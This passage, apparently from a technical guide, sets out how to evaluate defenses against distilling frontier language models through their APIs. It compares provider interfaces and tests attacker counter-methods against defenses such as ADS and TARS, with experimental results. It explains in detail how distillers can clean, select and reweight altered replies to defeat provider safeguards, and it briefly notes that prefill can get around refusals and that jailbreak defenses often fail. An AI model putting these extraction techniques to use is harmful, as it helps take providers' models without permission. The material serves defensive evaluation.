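Token probabilities have a longer history as a security problem. In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that they could use the probabilities from commercial APIs to recover the last layer of a model's weights. Many providers have restricted access to token probabilities because of work like this. The attack computed the weights directly, without training a student, and relied on the APIs of the time, so it doesn't show how much faster a student would learn from probabilities than from text today.

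An evaluator who does include probabilities has to say which ones, because ADS computes a new distribution for each token. If the API returned the teacher's original probabilities alongside the altered text, the attacker could train on them and ignore the text. If it returned the altered probabilities, the student would learn the distortion from them too.

### What the main providers expose

The table below relies on the guides from Anthropic and DeepSeek, OpenAI's guide to reasoning models and OpenAI's API reference, Google's *Gemini thinking*, and Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*. The dates matter because these settings change often. "Check" means an evaluator should send a test request to find out. The Google column covers Gemini 2.5 and 3, and newer models may differ.

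| | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 | Google, May–June 2026 | DeepSeek, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Fixed on the newest models | Check | Check | Adjustable only with reasoning off |
| Prefill | Rejected from Claude 4.6 on | Check | Check | Yes, in beta, for the answer and the reasoning |
| Earlier turns | Yes; edits can cause an error on the newest models | Yes; edits remove saved reasoning from GPT-6.2 on | Yes; caller must return encrypted reasoning unchanged | Yes |
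| Tools | Yes; caller can't force a call on several of the newest models | Yes | Yes | Yes; caller can force a call only with reasoning off |
| Reasoning | Summary, hidden by default on the newest models | Summary on request | Summary on request | Text of the reasoning |
| Token probabilities | Check | Optional for the answer; check on GPT-6 models | Check | Up to 20 tokens per position, for the answer and the reasoning |

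OpenAI's entry for token probabilities may overstate what is available. In a post on the company's forum, *message.output_text.logprobs is empty when Structured Outputs (json_schema) is enabled in Responses API*, a developer describes switching reasoning off to get them from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The GPT-6.2 models don't accept that setting, so if token probabilities still require it, these models return none.

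DeepSeek's interface is by far the most open of the four. It is also the closest to the published experiments, because it returns the reasoning and accepts prefill. The prefill result matters less for Anthropic's newest models, which reject prefill.

Some of the restrictions clearly target distillation. OpenAI removes saved reasoning when a caller switches to a less capable model or another organization partway through a conversation, and describes this as one of its "safeguards against distillation". Anthropic's reason for dropping prefill is less clear. Libon and colleagues take the decision as a sign that providers consider the interface relevant to security. That is plausible, but callers can also use prefill to get around a model's refusals, so Anthropic may have dropped it to prevent that instead.

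### One provider, several interfaces

A provider offers its models through several interfaces. For Claude, the company's guide lists Anthropic's own API and six cloud services run by, or jointly with, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers can also use Claude through subscriptions and coding agents.

Some settings are the same across services. AWS's *Extended thinking* describes summarized reasoning for Claude 4 models on Amazon's service, as on Anthropic's own API. Other settings depend on the product. ReqLLM, a software library for calling language models, documents an interface outside the public API that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses for some models. This interface keeps reasoning from earlier turns and doesn't allow several tool calls at once. On Google's developer forum, an undated answer to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* said that Gemini did not yet return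 token probabilities through an interface designed to match OpenAI's. This may not apply to Google's other interfaces.

The defense may also differ between products. Libon and colleagues describe leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which showed that the API silently added fake tool definitions to the system prompt in Anthropic's own command-line sessions. An attacker who collected replies through a cloud platform might never have encountered this defense.

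Even within one API, permissions depend on the model, the API version and sometimes the account. Claude's 4.5 models accept prefill when reasoning is off. According to Anthropic's September report, the company introduced its check on edited conversations for new accounts, so older accounts may have faced fewer restrictions on the same model.

An attacker can choose among routes to the teacher, and large companies reportedly switch between them already. A defense that works only on the strictest interface therefore protects very little if another interface serves the same teacher without the defense. Evaluators should judge a defense on the most permissive interface that can supply enough replies.

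The most permissive interface should be one that exists, not a collection of every feature found anywhere. Claude's 4.5 models don't accept prefill while reasoning is on, and DeepSeek's temperature setting has no effect while reasoning is on. An attacker who had prefill, reasoning and a working temperature setting all at once would be unrealistic. If one interface offers everything another does and more, testing the richer one is enough. Otherwise, each needs its own test. An older model with a looser interface counts too, but the evaluator should report it as a separate teacher, because its replies may be less useful to the attacker.

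### Transcripts of other people's conversations

The framework doesn't handle bought transcripts well. A company that buys logs, as SenseTime allegedly did, has a query budget of zero, so under the framework it would have nothing to train on. Counting the original users' calls as $Q$ doesn't fix this, because $Q$ stands for calls that the attacker can use as it likes.

The interface profile doesn't work for purchased logs either, because a batch may mix several products, system prompts and models. The buyer may not know which model wrote a reply, since a service can pass off one company's model as another's.

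A company that forwards its own users' requests to the teacher falls in between, since it can choose the settings and repeat a request but doesn't choose the questions. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to run a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The operator of such a service could log everything its customers did while the customers paid for the usage.

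If the attacker buys logs, the evaluator should replace $Q$ and $D$ with a description of a fixed collection: the number of transcripts, their subjects, the models and products they came from, what the logs include, and the share of replies that the defense altered. The evaluator can test this without buying stolen logs by taking prompts from people who agreed to share them, running each once through the defended teacher with the settings of an ordinary product, and training a student on the resulting transcripts.

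The share of altered replies depends on whether the provider judges requests or accounts. If it judges each request, the share should be close to the detector's false-alarm rate for ordinary users. If it judges accounts, everyone behind a flagged proxy account gets altered replies. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 2%, but the provider has flagged accounts that carry 80% of the proxy's traffic. Ngo and Chattopadhyay's defense had a clear effect only when it altered about three-quarters of the replies or more, so it would fail against the buyer if the provider judges requests, but might work if it judges accounts.

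### When a change requires a new test

Libon and colleagues recommend re-evaluating a defense whenever its interface changes. That is a safe rule but an expensive one, since providers change something every few weeks and each test means training more students. A provider can skip some of them. It needs a new test when a change does any of the following:

- gives the caller more control over what the teacher writes, such as prefill or a wider range of temperatures
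- returns more information, such as token probabilities or longer summaries
- adds, removes or reorders a step between the defense and the caller
- opens another route to the same teacher, such as a new cloud platform

If a defense has already passed, a change that only takes an option away from the caller doesn't call for a new test, because every attack that remains possible was possible before. A defense that failed is worth testing again, because the removed option may have caused the failure. Adding a summary falls under the third point, though it can look like a simple restriction, because it produces new text that may be cleaner than the original.

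The rule works only if the evaluator notices the change. In March 2026, one of OpenAI's settings for reasoning summaries began returning nothing on several models, as developers reported in the thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*. Someone in the thread confirmed the fault and passed it on to OpenAI. An outside evaluator could catch such changes by sending the same small set of requests every day and recording which settings the API accepts and what it returns.

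A provider can also screen a new feature before training any students, by running a few hundred prompts with and without the feature and comparing how often the defense changes the top token and how many answers are correct. In the prefill experiment, both measures shifted in the replies themselves. A clear shift is reason enough to run a full test, but the lack of one is a weaker reason to skip it, because a student may benefit from differences that neither measure captures.

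## Deciding what the attacker knows about the defense

An evaluator has to state what the attacker knows about the defense, because two attackers who collect identical replies through the same interface can train different students if only one of them knows that the provider altered the text. The table lists four levels of knowledge, with ADS as the example.

| Attacker's knowledge | What it means for ADS | When to assume it |
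|---|---|---|
| Unaware of any defense | Takes stray words and loops for ordinary model errors | As a baseline, or for a small attacker facing a new defense that leaves few visible marks |
| Suspects a defense | Notices odd replies and tries to clean them without knowing the cause | For any company that has distilled American models since September 2026 |
| Knows the method but not its settings | Has read the paper, but doesn't know $\lambda$, the proxy student or the task the provider wants to protect | When the method is public, or its effects are distinctive enough to give it away |
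| Knows everything except secret keys | Has the code, settings and proxy student, but can't predict the random draws behind a particular reply | When the provider wants to claim that the defense would survive a leak |

The date in the second row is when the US agencies published their advisory, which told AI companies to alter replies to suspected distillers. A large company would almost certainly have known about the advisory, and the agencies say that distillers were already checking for such changes.

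An attacker who doesn't know about the defense may still filter its training data. The *s1* project discarded most of its examples without trying to beat a defense, and the same routine selection would also remove a lot of gibberish.

Attackers can also learn about the defense during a campaign. Jiang notes that an attacker could identify which defense is running by comparing the replies to repeated queries, or by checking whether the reasoning is missing. The knowledge level on the form is therefore a starting point, and the evaluator should say whether the attacker may learn more from the replies.

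### What happened to earlier defenses

Security researchers learned from work on adversarial examples to test defenses against well-informed attackers. Adversarial examples are inputs, such as photographs, that an attacker changes slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Many defenses stopped existing attacks but failed against attacks designed to defeat them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a single conference. Seven worked mainly by depriving standard attacks of the gradients they needed. New attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

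In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise evaluators to design attacks for the particular defense and to assume that the attacker knows how it works. This assumption comes from Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A defense may use a secret, but the provider must be able to replace the secret easily, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system.

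Ngo and Chattopadhyay's stylistic corruption meets only half of that standard. The provider can change the key that determines its choice of styles at any time, but an attacker doesn't need the key because anyone who reads a reply can see its style.

Defenses for language models have fared no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defenses against jailbreaks, which get a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in text the model reads. They tuned general search methods to each defense and also used human attackers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero.

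*Hiding in Plain Sight* describes distillation in similar terms, as a game in which the provider moves first:

$$\max_{\tilde D\in\mathcal B}\;\min_{A\in\mathcal F}\;\mathbb E_x\left[\mathcal L\big(A(\tilde D);x\big)\right]$$

The provider picks the altered replies $\tilde D$ from a set $\mathcal B$ of acceptable alterations, such as those that stay close to the teacher's normal writing. The attacker then picks a procedure $A$ from a set $\mathcal F$ for cleaning the replies and training a student on them, and $\mathcal L$ is the student's loss. An attacker that knows more about the defense has a larger $\mathcal F$. Adding procedures can lower the attacker's minimum loss but never raise it, so a test with one fixed procedure from $\mathcal F$ may overstate the protection but can't understate it.

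The comparison with jailbreaks is limited because a jailbreaker finds out within seconds whether an attempt worked, whereas a distiller has to train a student first and so can try far fewer ideas. The 90% figure therefore can't be used to predict how often distillation defenses will fail. However, a distiller can store the replies and clean them again later, once someone has published a better method.

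### Can a provider rely on secrecy?

A provider could object that full knowledge is unrealistic. Its defense runs on its own servers, and nobody outside needs to know how it works. It could also change the defense every week, so an attacker who had figured out one version would soon face another. If the attacker in a test has the source code, a defense that works well in practice might fail the test.

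This objection is reasonable if the attacker is a start-up with one account and a few weeks, but much weaker if it is a large company that attacks for months. Leaked source code has already revealed one countermeasure, the fake tool definitions in Claude Code. Employees change jobs, and the provider sends the attacker thousands of samples of the defense's output.

Changing the defense often helps only if the new version behaves differently. Changing $\lambda$ in ADS leaves the same kinds of loops and stray words in the text, so the same clean-up should still work. Switching between unrelated methods would be more effective, but the provider would have to test each one for protection and for harm to customers. Changing the defense also doesn't protect replies that the attacker has already saved.

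Evaluators can measure how much a defense depends on secrecy by testing it at two levels of attacker knowledge. Suppose the student loses 20 points when the attacker only suspects a defense, and 4 points when the attacker knows everything but the keys. Then 16 of the 20 points depend on secrecy, and the provider can judge how long it expects to keep the secret. For a large company, the sensible default is to test against an attacker that knows the method but not the settings, and to use full knowledge as a stress test. For a start-up, it is usually enough to assume that the attacker suspects a defense.

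### Recognizing altered replies

A secret also won't last if the defense visibly damages the text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* argues that an attacker who can recognize altered replies can filter them out, ask again, or have a small model flag them. Suppose a share $q$ of the replies is altered, and the attacker's filter catches a share $h$ of those while wrongly discarding a share $f$ of the normal ones. The altered share of what remains is

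$$\frac{q(1-h)}{q(1-h)+(1-q)(1-f)}$$

Suppose a provider alters 80% of its replies, and the attacker's filter catches 90% of the altered replies but wrongly discards 5% of the normal ones. The attacker keeps 27% of all replies, and only about 30% of those are altered, which is too few for a defense like stylistic corruption to work.

The study proposes a less conspicuous defense, Thought Anchor Removals (TARS), which deletes "thought anchors" from a finished reasoning trace. These are whole sentences with an unusually strong influence on the rest of the reasoning. Many of them state a plan or express doubt, much like the self-talk that Ding and colleagues' PART removes.

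TARS finds these sentences using attention heads, the parts of a model that draw on earlier text as it writes. Most heads spread their attention widely, but a few focus on the same handful of sentences. Using 200 sample traces, TARS picks the 32 heads with the most concentrated attention, then scores each sentence by the attention it receives through those heads from text more than four sentences later. It deletes up to $k$ sentences, starting with expressions of uncertainty, then plans, then self-checks, in order of highest score within each group. It keeps the problem setup and final answer, so the teacher's measured accuracy doesn't change.

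In most of the mathematics tests, students did worse as $k$ rose, and deleting random sentences did much less harm. However, TARS did not lower students' scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

To test how noticeable the changes were, the researchers compared defended traces from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher with undefended traces for the same problems. They measured perplexity, which is how surprising another model (here Llama-3-8B-Instruct) finds the text, along with distances in wording and meaning. A third model, Qwen3 8B, rated how well each trace read, from 1 to 5. These are the results for the mildest and strongest settings tested:

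| Dataset and defense | Perplexity relative to undefended | Distance in wording | Distance in meaning | Rating | Teacher accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, undefended | 1.00 | – | – | 4.62 | 54.7 |
| ADS, $\lambda=0.08$ | 1.02 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 4.44 | 53.8 |
| ADS, $\lambda=0.18$ | 1.02 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 2.97 | 40.2 |
| TARS, $k=5$ | 1.24 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 4.34 | 54.7 |
| TARS, $k=30$ | 2.75 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 2.56 | 54.7 |
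| GSM8K, undefended | 1.00 | – | – | 4.89 | 88.9 |
| ADS, $\lambda=0.08$ | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 3.04 | 38.6 |
| ADS, $\lambda=0.18$ | 0.91 | 0.84 | 1.04 | 1.35 | 11.4 |
| TARS, $k=5$ | 1.65 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 4.68 | 88.9 |
| TARS, $k=30$ | 6.78 | 0.94 | 1.33 | 1.06 | 88.9 |

TARS output stays close to the original wording and reads well with five deletions. With thirty, so little of a GSM8K solution is left that the rating falls below that of even the strongest ADS setting. TARS is therefore hard to notice only when it makes few deletions, which is also when it tends to protect least.

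ADS scores better on perplexity, but the study mistakenly counts any lower value as better for the defense. A ratio to normal perplexity well below 1 is also suspicious, because repetitive loops are easy to predict. On MMLU-Pro, ADS reduced perplexity to about 0.6 of normal. Its near-normal averages on MATH may come from stray words raising perplexity while loops lower it.

Counting repetition separates the two defenses more clearly. In another run on MATH, with $\lambda$ at 0.11, repetition made up 41% of the tokens in ADS traces, and half of those traces ended in a loop. Undefended and TARS traces had almost no repetition. A very simple filter would catch many ADS traces. In the same study, asking each question four times also helped the attacker against ADS but not against TARS.

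However, most of the ADS settings were too strong to be realistic. In the repetition run, the teacher's accuracy fell from 56% to 36%, and on GSM8K even the mildest setting lowered it by 50 points. The only ADS setting in the table that a provider might use is $\lambda=0.08$ on MATH. At that setting, ADS got a slightly higher rating than TARS with five deletions. The results show that ADS is easy to spot when applied heavily, but they don't show that a usable version would be.

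The two distances also favor TARS, because a TARS trace is an edited copy of the original, while ADS has to write a new one. Two undefended traces for the same problem would differ as well, but the study doesn't report by how much. More importantly, if the provider alters every reply, the attacker has no originals for comparison and has to judge each reply on its own.

The study also derives a theoretical limit on how much random deletions change the statistics of the text:

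$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le k\,m\,\ln\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

Here $k$ is the number of separate deletions, $m$ is the number of earlier tokens that influence the next one, and $\gamma$ is a lower limit on the probability of any token the model may choose. The bound is too loose to reassure a provider. Even with five deletions, only 10 earlier tokens influencing the next one, and 50 possible tokens at each step, the bound is at least 196. A detector can be right more than 99% of the time when the divergence is only 5. TARS also chooses its deletions by content instead of at random, which adds another term to the bound.

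A more direct test would give a detector a mixture of defended and undefended replies, one at a time, and report how many defended ones it catches at a false positive rate of, say, 1%. The detector should match the attacker's knowledge. A general check of fluency and repetition is enough to represent an attacker that suspects a defense, while an attacker that knows the method should be represented by a detector trained on examples of it.

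### Altering replies only for suspected accounts

The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest that providers change their responses to suspected distillers, for example by giving shallower reasoning, using alternative but correct lines of reasoning, or varying the style, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). CyberInsider adds that providers could send suspicious requests to less capable models. The provider wouldn't tell the customer, because a distiller who knew about the change would look for a way around it.

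This approach avoids the main drawback of ADS because most customers get normal replies. But a test that alters all of the attacker's replies and nobody else's assumes a perfect detector. Detection is difficult because, in Anthropic's example, a prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning looks harmless by itself. The provider can recognize the attack only when such prompts repeat across accounts, and by then it may have answered many of them normally.

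The delay before the provider starts altering replies can determine the test's result. Suppose an attacker uses each account at a steady rate for a week, and the provider starts altering replies after two days. At most 71% of the replies are altered. If the detector also misses one account in ten, the maximum falls to 64%. Both figures are below the 75% at which Ngo and Chattopadhyay saw a pronounced effect. The evaluator should therefore account for the delay when entering the share of altered replies on the form.

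The evaluator should separately measure how often the defense wrongly suspects ordinary customers. If a provider has 10,000 business customers, of whom 100 are distillers, a detector that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 90 distillers and 99 ordinary customers. CyberInsider says the agencies intend the alterations for high-confidence cases, which should reduce the number of ordinary customers affected but would let more distillers through. The evaluator should therefore report the rates of missed distillers and wrongly flagged customers at several thresholds.

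Average quality hides the harm to customers who get altered replies by mistake. If those replies are 20 points less accurate and 1% of customers get them, average accuracy falls by only 0.2 points. But those customers lose the full 20 points and don't know why, so they may not think to check the answers or ask again. They are also likely to be heavy users. Paganini (2026), in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, expects false alarms at organizations where many developers make large numbers of requests at once. SecureWorld also mentions benchmarking, and notes that legitimate heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting worse replies. The false-alarm rate should therefore be measured on customers like these, since it will probably be much lower for casual users.

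If the provider alters replies only for accounts it suspects, the attacker can also compare altered and normal replies to the same question. The distances in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, which are unrealistic when every reply is altered, are relevant in this case. An evaluator can give a simulated attacker replies from a suspected account and a normal one, with replies from two normal accounts as a control. The evaluator can then report how often the attacker identifies the suspected account and how many replies it needs, since a change too small to notice in one reply may be obvious in an average over several hundred.

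The evaluator should also compare silent alteration with closing the account. Answers from a weaker model may still give the attacker useful training data, which closing the account would prevent. Silent alteration has an advantage if the attacker wastes time and money before noticing, or if the altered replies make the student worse. If the attacker notices within a day and discards that day's replies, the provider gains little over closing the account, and it has given worse answers to any customers it wrongly suspected.

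Outside evaluators may have trouble running these tests. According to SecureWorld, the advisory says providers should tell safety researchers and third-party evaluators about changes instead of silently degrading the replies they receive. This keeps their other measurements accurate, but an evaluator who receives only normal replies can't tell how well the defense works. The provider would have to supply a test account that it deliberately treats as a suspected attacker's, along with its detector's error rates.

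## Testing an attacker that selects and reweights what it collects

After collecting replies, an attacker can still choose what the student learns from. It can delete obvious damage, discard wrong answers, keep the best of several replies to a question, or give the most useful replies more weight in training. A test that omits these steps only shows how the defense performs against an attacker that trains on the replies as received.

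### Deleting obvious damage

ADS often makes the teacher repeat itself. In one example from Libon and colleagues, the teacher correctly works out that a man spends 72 minutes a day on his dog, then writes "xD" over and over. A short program can remove this repetition. Theirs makes three passes over each reply, cutting any run of five or more identical characters to one, deleting lines that repeat the line before, and reducing repeated phrases of up to six tokens to a single copy.

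With one call per prompt ($Q = D$), this program alone raised the student above its undistilled baseline at every strength of ADS that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. Without it, students at the stronger settings fell below the baseline, so training on the replies appeared to be harmful. Using some of the same calls for retries added little.

Libon and colleagues compared several ways of cleaning up the replies, all with one call per prompt:

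| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition deletion | Removes repeated characters, lines and phrases | Student above its baseline at all usable strengths |
| Repetition deletion, then token deletion | GPT-4o mini marks noisy tokens to delete | Student lost only about as much accuracy as the teacher |
| Rephrasing | The student model rewrites each reply after seeing two examples | Similar at usable strengths; about 40% accuracy at higher ones |
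| Repetition deletion with added self-talk | Inserts up to 12 phrases such as "wait" | Little better than repetition deletion alone |
| Repetition deletion, then a perplexity filter | Deletes tokens that the student finds improbable | Worse than repetition deletion alone |
| Discarding wrong answers | Drops the whole reply | Marginal gain |

The perplexity filter probably failed because it deletes improbable tokens whether they are junk or something the student hasn't learned yet. The self-talk was an attempt to reverse the defense of Ding and colleagues, which removes such phrases. It did little against ADS, which doesn't remove them, so the result doesn't show how well it would work against Ding and colleagues' defense.

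Deleting repetition works against ADS because ADS damages text in a recognizable way. It would do little against stylistic corruption, which leaves few repeats to delete and has to be rewritten instead. Ngo and Chattopadhyay think the wordier styles became good training material after rewriting because they contained more detail than the terse "scratchpad" style. Because the right cleaning method depends on the damage, an evaluator should read a sample of defended replies before choosing one.

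### Discarding wrong answers

Jiang points out that checking answers is the obvious response to a defense that plants wrong ones. This helped only marginally against ADS. When the defense is set to a usable strength, most answers are correct anyway, and the attacker can tell little about the surrounding text from a correct answer. The reply about the dog would pass the check with every "xD" intact. The attacker also uses up a prompt on each reply it discards.

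Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* that, even without a defense, the correctness of a teacher's solutions weakly predicts how well students learn from them. They had eleven teachers solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems, trained five students on each teacher's solutions, and looked for measurements of the solutions that predicted the students' scores. The share of correct answers had an average rank correlation of 0.33 with those scores, where 1 is a perfect match in order.

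Answer checking should help more when the damage causes wrong answers. This happens under heavy ADS, where many replies never reach an answer.

### Choosing one of several replies

An attacker that can make extra API calls can collect several replies to each problem and train on one of them. *Hiding in Plain Sight* tests this with four replies per problem against ADS and TARS, which deletes influential sentences. The teacher was the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the student was Gemma-3-1B, and the training set had 2,470 problems from MATH. TARS deleted ten sentences per reply, and ADS used $\lambda = 0.11$.

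The researchers first used the same rule for both defenses. The attacker discards wrong answers and keeps the longest remaining reply, or the longest overall if all four are wrong. This rule suits TARS, because losing ten sentences harms a long reply less than a short one, but it is a poor fit for ADS, whose long replies are often stuck in a loop.

The attacker was then given a separate rule for each defense. Against TARS it still prefers the longest correct reply, and against ADS it prefers the shortest. In both cases it skips replies that hit the length limit or are mostly repetition, then deletes repeated text from the one it keeps. The deletion removed an average of 239 tokens from each ADS reply and almost none from TARS replies.

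The table gives two student scores. For the prompted score, the researchers added the start of a final-answer line after the student's reply and let the student complete it.

| Defense | Selection | Correct training replies (%) | Student, unprompted (%) | Student, prompted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARS | None, one reply | 55.6 | 9.8 | 11.9 |
| TARS | Longest correct | 68.6 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| TARS | Fitted rule | 68.6 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
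| ADS | None, one reply | 36.6 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| ADS | Longest correct | 71.8 | 8.4 | 11.0 |
| ADS | Fitted rule | 71.8 | 9.2 | 10.5 |

Changing the attacker's selection rule reverses the ranking of the defenses. Under the common rule, which keeps the longest correct reply, students learn less from ADS than from TARS, so ADS looks like the better defense. Under the fitted rules, TARS looks better. The common rule may have misranked the defenses because it used the wrong selection method for ADS. The unprompted scores partly support this explanation, since they show that the common rule understated what an attacker could get out of ADS.

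But a real attacker would try both rules and keep the better student. Its best scores against TARS are 11.9% prompted and 10.1% unprompted, compared with 11.0% and 9.2% against ADS. ADS is therefore the slightly stronger defense on both measures, as it was under the common rule. The fitted rules ranked the defenses misleadingly because the rule designed for TARS worked worse than no selection. An evaluator should run every rule against every defense, including "no selection", and compare the attacker's best results. The attacker should choose its rule using separate validation problems, because choosing it on the final test would inflate its score.

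Even that ranking is uncertain, because each score comes from a single training run. In MATH experiments by Allouah and colleagues, standard errors over three runs ranged from 1.0 to 2.9 points for students of defended teachers, which implies that single runs typically vary by about 2 to 5 points. Their student was a different model, but a one-point gap between TARS and ADS could easily be chance.

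Only ADS lowered the teacher's accuracy, so the two defenses weren't matched for harm to customers. The comparison also lacks students trained on undefended replies with and without selection. Choosing the best of four might have helped those students too, in which case some of the gain against ADS didn't come from undoing the defense.

### Weighting replies by their usefulness

Selection either keeps a reply or drops it. Allouah and colleagues consider an attacker that gives each reply a weight, and they describe the contest with the provider as a game:

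$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\;\max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{eff}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[v(x,y)\right]$$

Here $v(x,y)$ is the value of reply $y$ to prompt $x$ for training the student. The provider chooses the defended teacher $\pi_{\text{rel}}$ to keep the average value low. The attacker then chooses $\pi_{\text{eff}}$, the mix of replies the student effectively trains on, to raise that average.

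Each side has a budget, measured as an average Kullback–Leibler divergence. The provider's budget $\varepsilon$ limits how far the defended teacher may move from the original teacher, since a large change would make the product much worse. The attacker's budget $\rho$ is the adaptation budget from the threat model.

For a given defended teacher, the attacker's best choice has a simple form. Take one prompt, and let $p_i$ be the share of reply $i$ among the teacher's replies, $v_i$ its value and $w_i$ its weight in training. The attacker maximizes the average value minus a charge for moving away from the original shares:

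$$\sum_i w_i v_i-\frac{1}{\eta}\sum_i w_i\ln\frac{w_i}{p_i}$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with the weights adding up to 1, makes $\ln(w_i/p_i)$ equal to $\eta v_i$ plus a constant. Therefore

$$w_i\;\propto\;p_i\,e^{\eta v_i}$$

The sharpness $\eta$ grows with the attacker's budget. When $\eta$ is zero, the attacker is passive, and when $\eta$ is very high, it trains only on the best replies.

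Suppose three equally common replies have values of 2, 1 and −1. With $\eta = 1$, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, so the weights are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. These weights require a budget $\rho$ of about 0.38. With $\eta = 0.5$, the weights are 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, and the budget is 0.15. The harmful reply keeps some weight in both cases, which protects the attacker a little if its estimates of value are wrong.

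#### Measuring value

The attacker needs a number for $v$. Allouah and colleagues use

$$v(x,y)=-\left\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta),\;\nabla\log p_S(y\mid x)\right\rangle$$

where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights, $p_S$ is the student's probability for the reply, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the student's loss on a held-out set of problems from the target task. A reply has a high value if a small training step toward it would reduce that loss. Training proceeds in batches. For each batch, the attacker computes the gradient of the held-out loss, scores every reply, turns the scores into weights, and updates the student. It then repeats the scoring with the updated student, so a reply can lose value once the student has learned what it teaches.

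ADS uses this quantity with the sign reversed. The attacker has an advantage because it can measure the effect on the actual student, while the provider has to estimate it with a proxy.

The formula in the theory compares replies to the same prompt, but the experiment had only one reply per prompt, so the attacker compared replies to different problems within a batch of six. This let it give less weight to a whole problem, which the theory doesn't allow. Because the weights in each batch add up to 1, six bad replies together count as much as six good ones. An attacker that compared replies across the whole dataset might do better.

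#### Why average damage is the wrong target

The game also shows a weakness in defenses that only lower the average value of a reply. They are enough against a passive attacker, but one that reweights can make up for the low average by giving more weight to a few very useful replies.

Suppose one defense gives every reply a value of 1, while a second gives nine in ten replies a value of 0 and the tenth a value of 5. The second defense has the lower average, 0.5, so it looks better against a passive attacker. With $\eta = 1$, however, a reweighting attacker puts 94% of its weight on the replies worth 5 and gets an average of 4.7, compared with 1 against the first defense.

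Allouah and colleagues derive a condition for the provider's best defense in the full game, and this condition heavily penalizes rare, valuable replies. But the practical defenses they tested, including ADS, follow from a simpler rule that lowers only the average. Nobody has yet built and tested a defense based on the full game.

### How much reweighting recovered

Allouah and colleagues used the same teacher, proxy and student as the original ADS experiments. For GSM8K, they trained the student on replies to 5,238 problems, held out 2,246 more to measure value, and used 1,319 for the final test. For MATH, the corresponding numbers were 5,000, 2,500 and 5,000. Both kinds of student trained for three passes with LoRA, and the reweighting student used a sharpness of 0.5.

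The table shows accuracy in percent, with standard errors over three seeds where the paper reports them. Time is relative to the undefended teacher. Product-of-Experts is the group's own defense.

| Test and defense | Teacher | Passive student | Reweighting student | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2 ± 0.04 | 57 | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K, ADS | 82.1 ± 0.4 | 34 | 51.5 ± 1.5 | 2.9 |
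| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 81.6 ± 0.5 | 39 | 49.5 ± 1.2 | 1.6 |
| MATH, none | 61.8 ± 0.3 | 15.2 ± 0.3 | 15.3 ± 0.4 | 1.0 |
| MATH, ADS | 61.2 ± 0.4 | 9.0 ± 1.3 | 13.5 ± 1.0 | 3.9 |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60.1 ± 0.5 | 9.0 ± 2.9 | 12.9 ± 1.1 | 2.3 |

On GSM8K, reweighting recovered about 17 of the 23 points that the passive student lost because of ADS. The student still lost about 5 points, roughly the same as the teacher's customers did. Reweighting made almost no difference with the undefended teacher, so the gain came from undoing the defense rather than from better training in general.

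The MATH results point the same way but are less convincing. Reweighting raised the ADS student from 9% to 13%, about 2.7 times the combined standard error. For Product-of-Experts, the gain was only 1.3 times the standard error, which could be chance. The undefended student also reached only 15%, which leaves little room to measure a defense's effect. The length limit may partly explain this low score. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, half of this teacher's undefended MATH replies reached a 2,048-token limit. Allouah and colleagues stopped the reasoning at 1,024 tokens, so their student probably trained on many unfinished solutions.

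The undistilled baseline is also puzzling. This group's student, Llama-3.2-3B, scored only 0.76% on GSM8K before training, so even the passive ADS student gained more than 33 points. Libon and colleagues used the same model and dataset but found that ADS could push the student below its baseline, so their baseline must have been much higher. They prompted the student for a final answer, and the two groups may have extracted answers differently, which may explain the gap. Whether ADS replies are "worse than useless" therefore depends partly on how the evaluator scores the untrained student.

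#### Does simple cleaning do as well?

Reweighting takes more computation than filtering, so Allouah and colleagues checked whether a simple filter would be enough. They discarded replies that contained characters from an unexpected script or repeated a token more than eight times in a row. On GSM8K, this raised the passive student's accuracy by 2.6 points under ADS and 5.5 points under Product-of-Experts. Reweighting the unfiltered replies raised accuracy above the filter's result by 15.7 and 12.7 points, respectively.

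But this filter discards the whole reply, while the program used by Libon and colleagues deletes the repeated text and keeps the rest. In the dog example, the filter would discard a correct solution that the program would keep. Neither group compared reweighting with deletion, so it isn't clear how much of the 15.7 points a simple script could have recovered. An evaluator should test deletion first, then reweighting, then both together.

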